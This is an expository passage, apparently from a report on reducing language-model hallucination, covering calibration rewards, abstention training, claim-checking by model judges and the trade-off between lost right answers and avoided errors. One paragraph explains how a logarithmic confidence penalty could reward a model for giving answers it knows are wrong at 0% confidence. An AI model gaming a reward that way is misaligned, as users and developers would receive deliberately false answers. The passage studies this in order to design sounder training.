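Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, conclude from earlier research that retrieval reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. They also warn that citations are easier to display than to verify, so sources may increase users' trust more than accuracy. In their own study, 193 people gave chatbots prompts meant to provoke hallucinations, then rated the answers on a scale from −1 to +1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy but 0.18 for how well users could verify the sources. The ratings are opinions, and nobody checked the answers, but they suggest that users notice weak sourcing when asked about it.

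### Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. They then rewarded it with

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards a right answer, and the second is the Brier score, which penalises inaccurate confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one at 90% costs 0.81.

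If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected reward works out as

$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns *p*² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

This balance depends on the choice of penalty. Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, can favor deliberate errors. With that penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is given with 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A model could get 0 by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating 0% confidence.

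The researchers trained a base model with 7 billion weights on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The table compares the result with that of ordinary training, which rewards only right answers.

| | Right, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Right, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests | AUROC, six other tests |
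|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Reward for answers and confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

On the trained task, the new reward nearly eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other tests it did much better than ordinary training, which made calibration worse than in the base model. But a calibration error of 21 points is still large, and an AUROC of 0.68 means that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one only about two times in three. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. The model was small even for 2025, so these effects may be much larger or smaller in current models.

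The reward also doesn't teach a model to abstain, because a guess at X's birthday with an honest confidence of 1 in 365 still earns slightly more than zero. Someone has to decide whether to show such an answer, and the stated confidence helps only if the user sees it.

### Training a model to abstain

Abstention training directly rewards a model for saying "I don't know". In the experiment by Wei and colleagues with a small Llama model, it led to about one fewer right answer for every seven or eight errors it avoided, compared with training that rewarded only right answers.

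Commercial models such as Gemini 4 Carbon show that developers can train a lot of restraint into a model, although the companies rarely say which training methods produced it.

Abstention training can teach a model to decline questions when it is uncertain, but it can't help much with confident errors, so those remain. Stronger abstention training makes the model decline more questions it could have answered.

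### Checking claims after writing

A system can also check an answer before the user sees it. It splits the text into claims, looks for evidence on each one, and removes or flags those that fail. This works best when there is a reliable source to compare with. Müller and colleagues note that advice and forecasts often lack one. If another language model does the checking, it can also make errors.

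Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, tested 29 models on his own biography, where he could easily recognise false claims. Leading models used as judges identified known hallucinations with an F1 score of 0.93. This score combines the share of hallucinations that a judge catches with the share of the claims it flags that are in fact hallucinations.

That is a good result, but such a judge could still raise many false alarms on text with few errors. Suppose it catches 93% of false claims and wrongly flags 7% of true ones, which would give an F1 of 0.93 on a test where half the claims are false. In a long report with 980 true claims and 20 false ones, it would catch about 19 of the false claims but also flag about 69 true ones. Deleting every flagged claim would remove more than three true claims for each false one, so it would be better to search again for evidence on the flagged claims or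 have a person review them.

### The price of restraint

All these methods depend on separating right answers from wrong ones. The better they do this, the fewer right answers a model loses by abstaining to avoid errors. Suppose a model would get 700 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong if it answered them all. The table groups its answers by confidence, using invented figures. The last column shows how many right answers the model loses for each error it avoids by withholding that group.

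| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 150 | 20 | 130 | 0.15 |
| Unsure | 150 | 60 | 90 | 0.67 |
| Fairly sure | 200 | 140 | 60 | 2.3 |
| Very sure | 500 | 480 | 20 | 24 |

If the model withholds only its guesses, it avoids 130 errors and loses 20 right answers. If it also withholds the answers it is unsure about, 620 right answers and 80 errors remain. Withholding the "fairly sure" answers as well avoids another 60 errors but loses 140 right answers, leaving 480 right and 20 wrong.

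How many answers the model should withhold depends on how much harm an error does. If an error cancels the benefit of one right answer, the model should withhold the first two groups. If an error cancels three, it should also withhold the "fairly sure" answers, because the 60 errors in that group would cancel 180 right answers and the group has only 140. The model should give its "very sure" answers even if an error cancels nine. To avoid the last 20 errors using this signal alone, it would have to withhold all 480 remaining right answers.

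With a perfect signal, the model could avoid all 300 errors and keep all 700 right answers. With an uninformative signal, it would lose 2.3 right answers for each error avoided, right from the start. The signal in the table has an AUROC of about 0.89, above the average of 0.79 for semantic entropy, though some probes of hidden states have scored even higher.

Kalai and colleagues tried the two-answer consistency check on frontier models. For each right answer it lost, the check avoided about two errors by Gemini 3 Pro and about four by GPT-5. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use, since losing a right answer may matter much more to a user who can't look it up elsewhere.

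### Questions that training cannot settle

Some questions would remain difficult even for a model with an excellent confidence signal. If nobody has published a person's birthday, the model can only say that it doesn't know. Saying "I couldn't find a public record" is safer than saying "there is no public record", because the second statement could be false.

Ambiguous names cause a different problem. Suppose there are two dentists called Maria Silva, and a user asks when Maria Silva was born. A model may find the correct date for one of them and give it to a user who meant the other. Checking the date against its source would not reveal the error because, as with the earlier question about phones, the error depends on what the user meant. The model can ask which Maria Silva the user means, or say which one its answer is about, but only if it detects that there are two.

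In other cases the question contains a mistake. If someone asks in which year X won the Nobel Prize, and X never won one, any year is wrong. "I don't know" avoids a false statement but may leave the user believing that X won. The best reply is that X has not won a Nobel Prize, which a model can establish because the list of winners is public and complete. There may be no such list for a local chess tournament in 1987, so a model that finds no record of X winning it can't safely deny that X won, and should say only that it found no record.

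Training for other skills can make models worse at handling unanswerable questions. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a test that includes such questions, on which training models to reason often made them worse at abstaining. A model that has learned to keep working until it reaches an answer may do the same when no answer exists.
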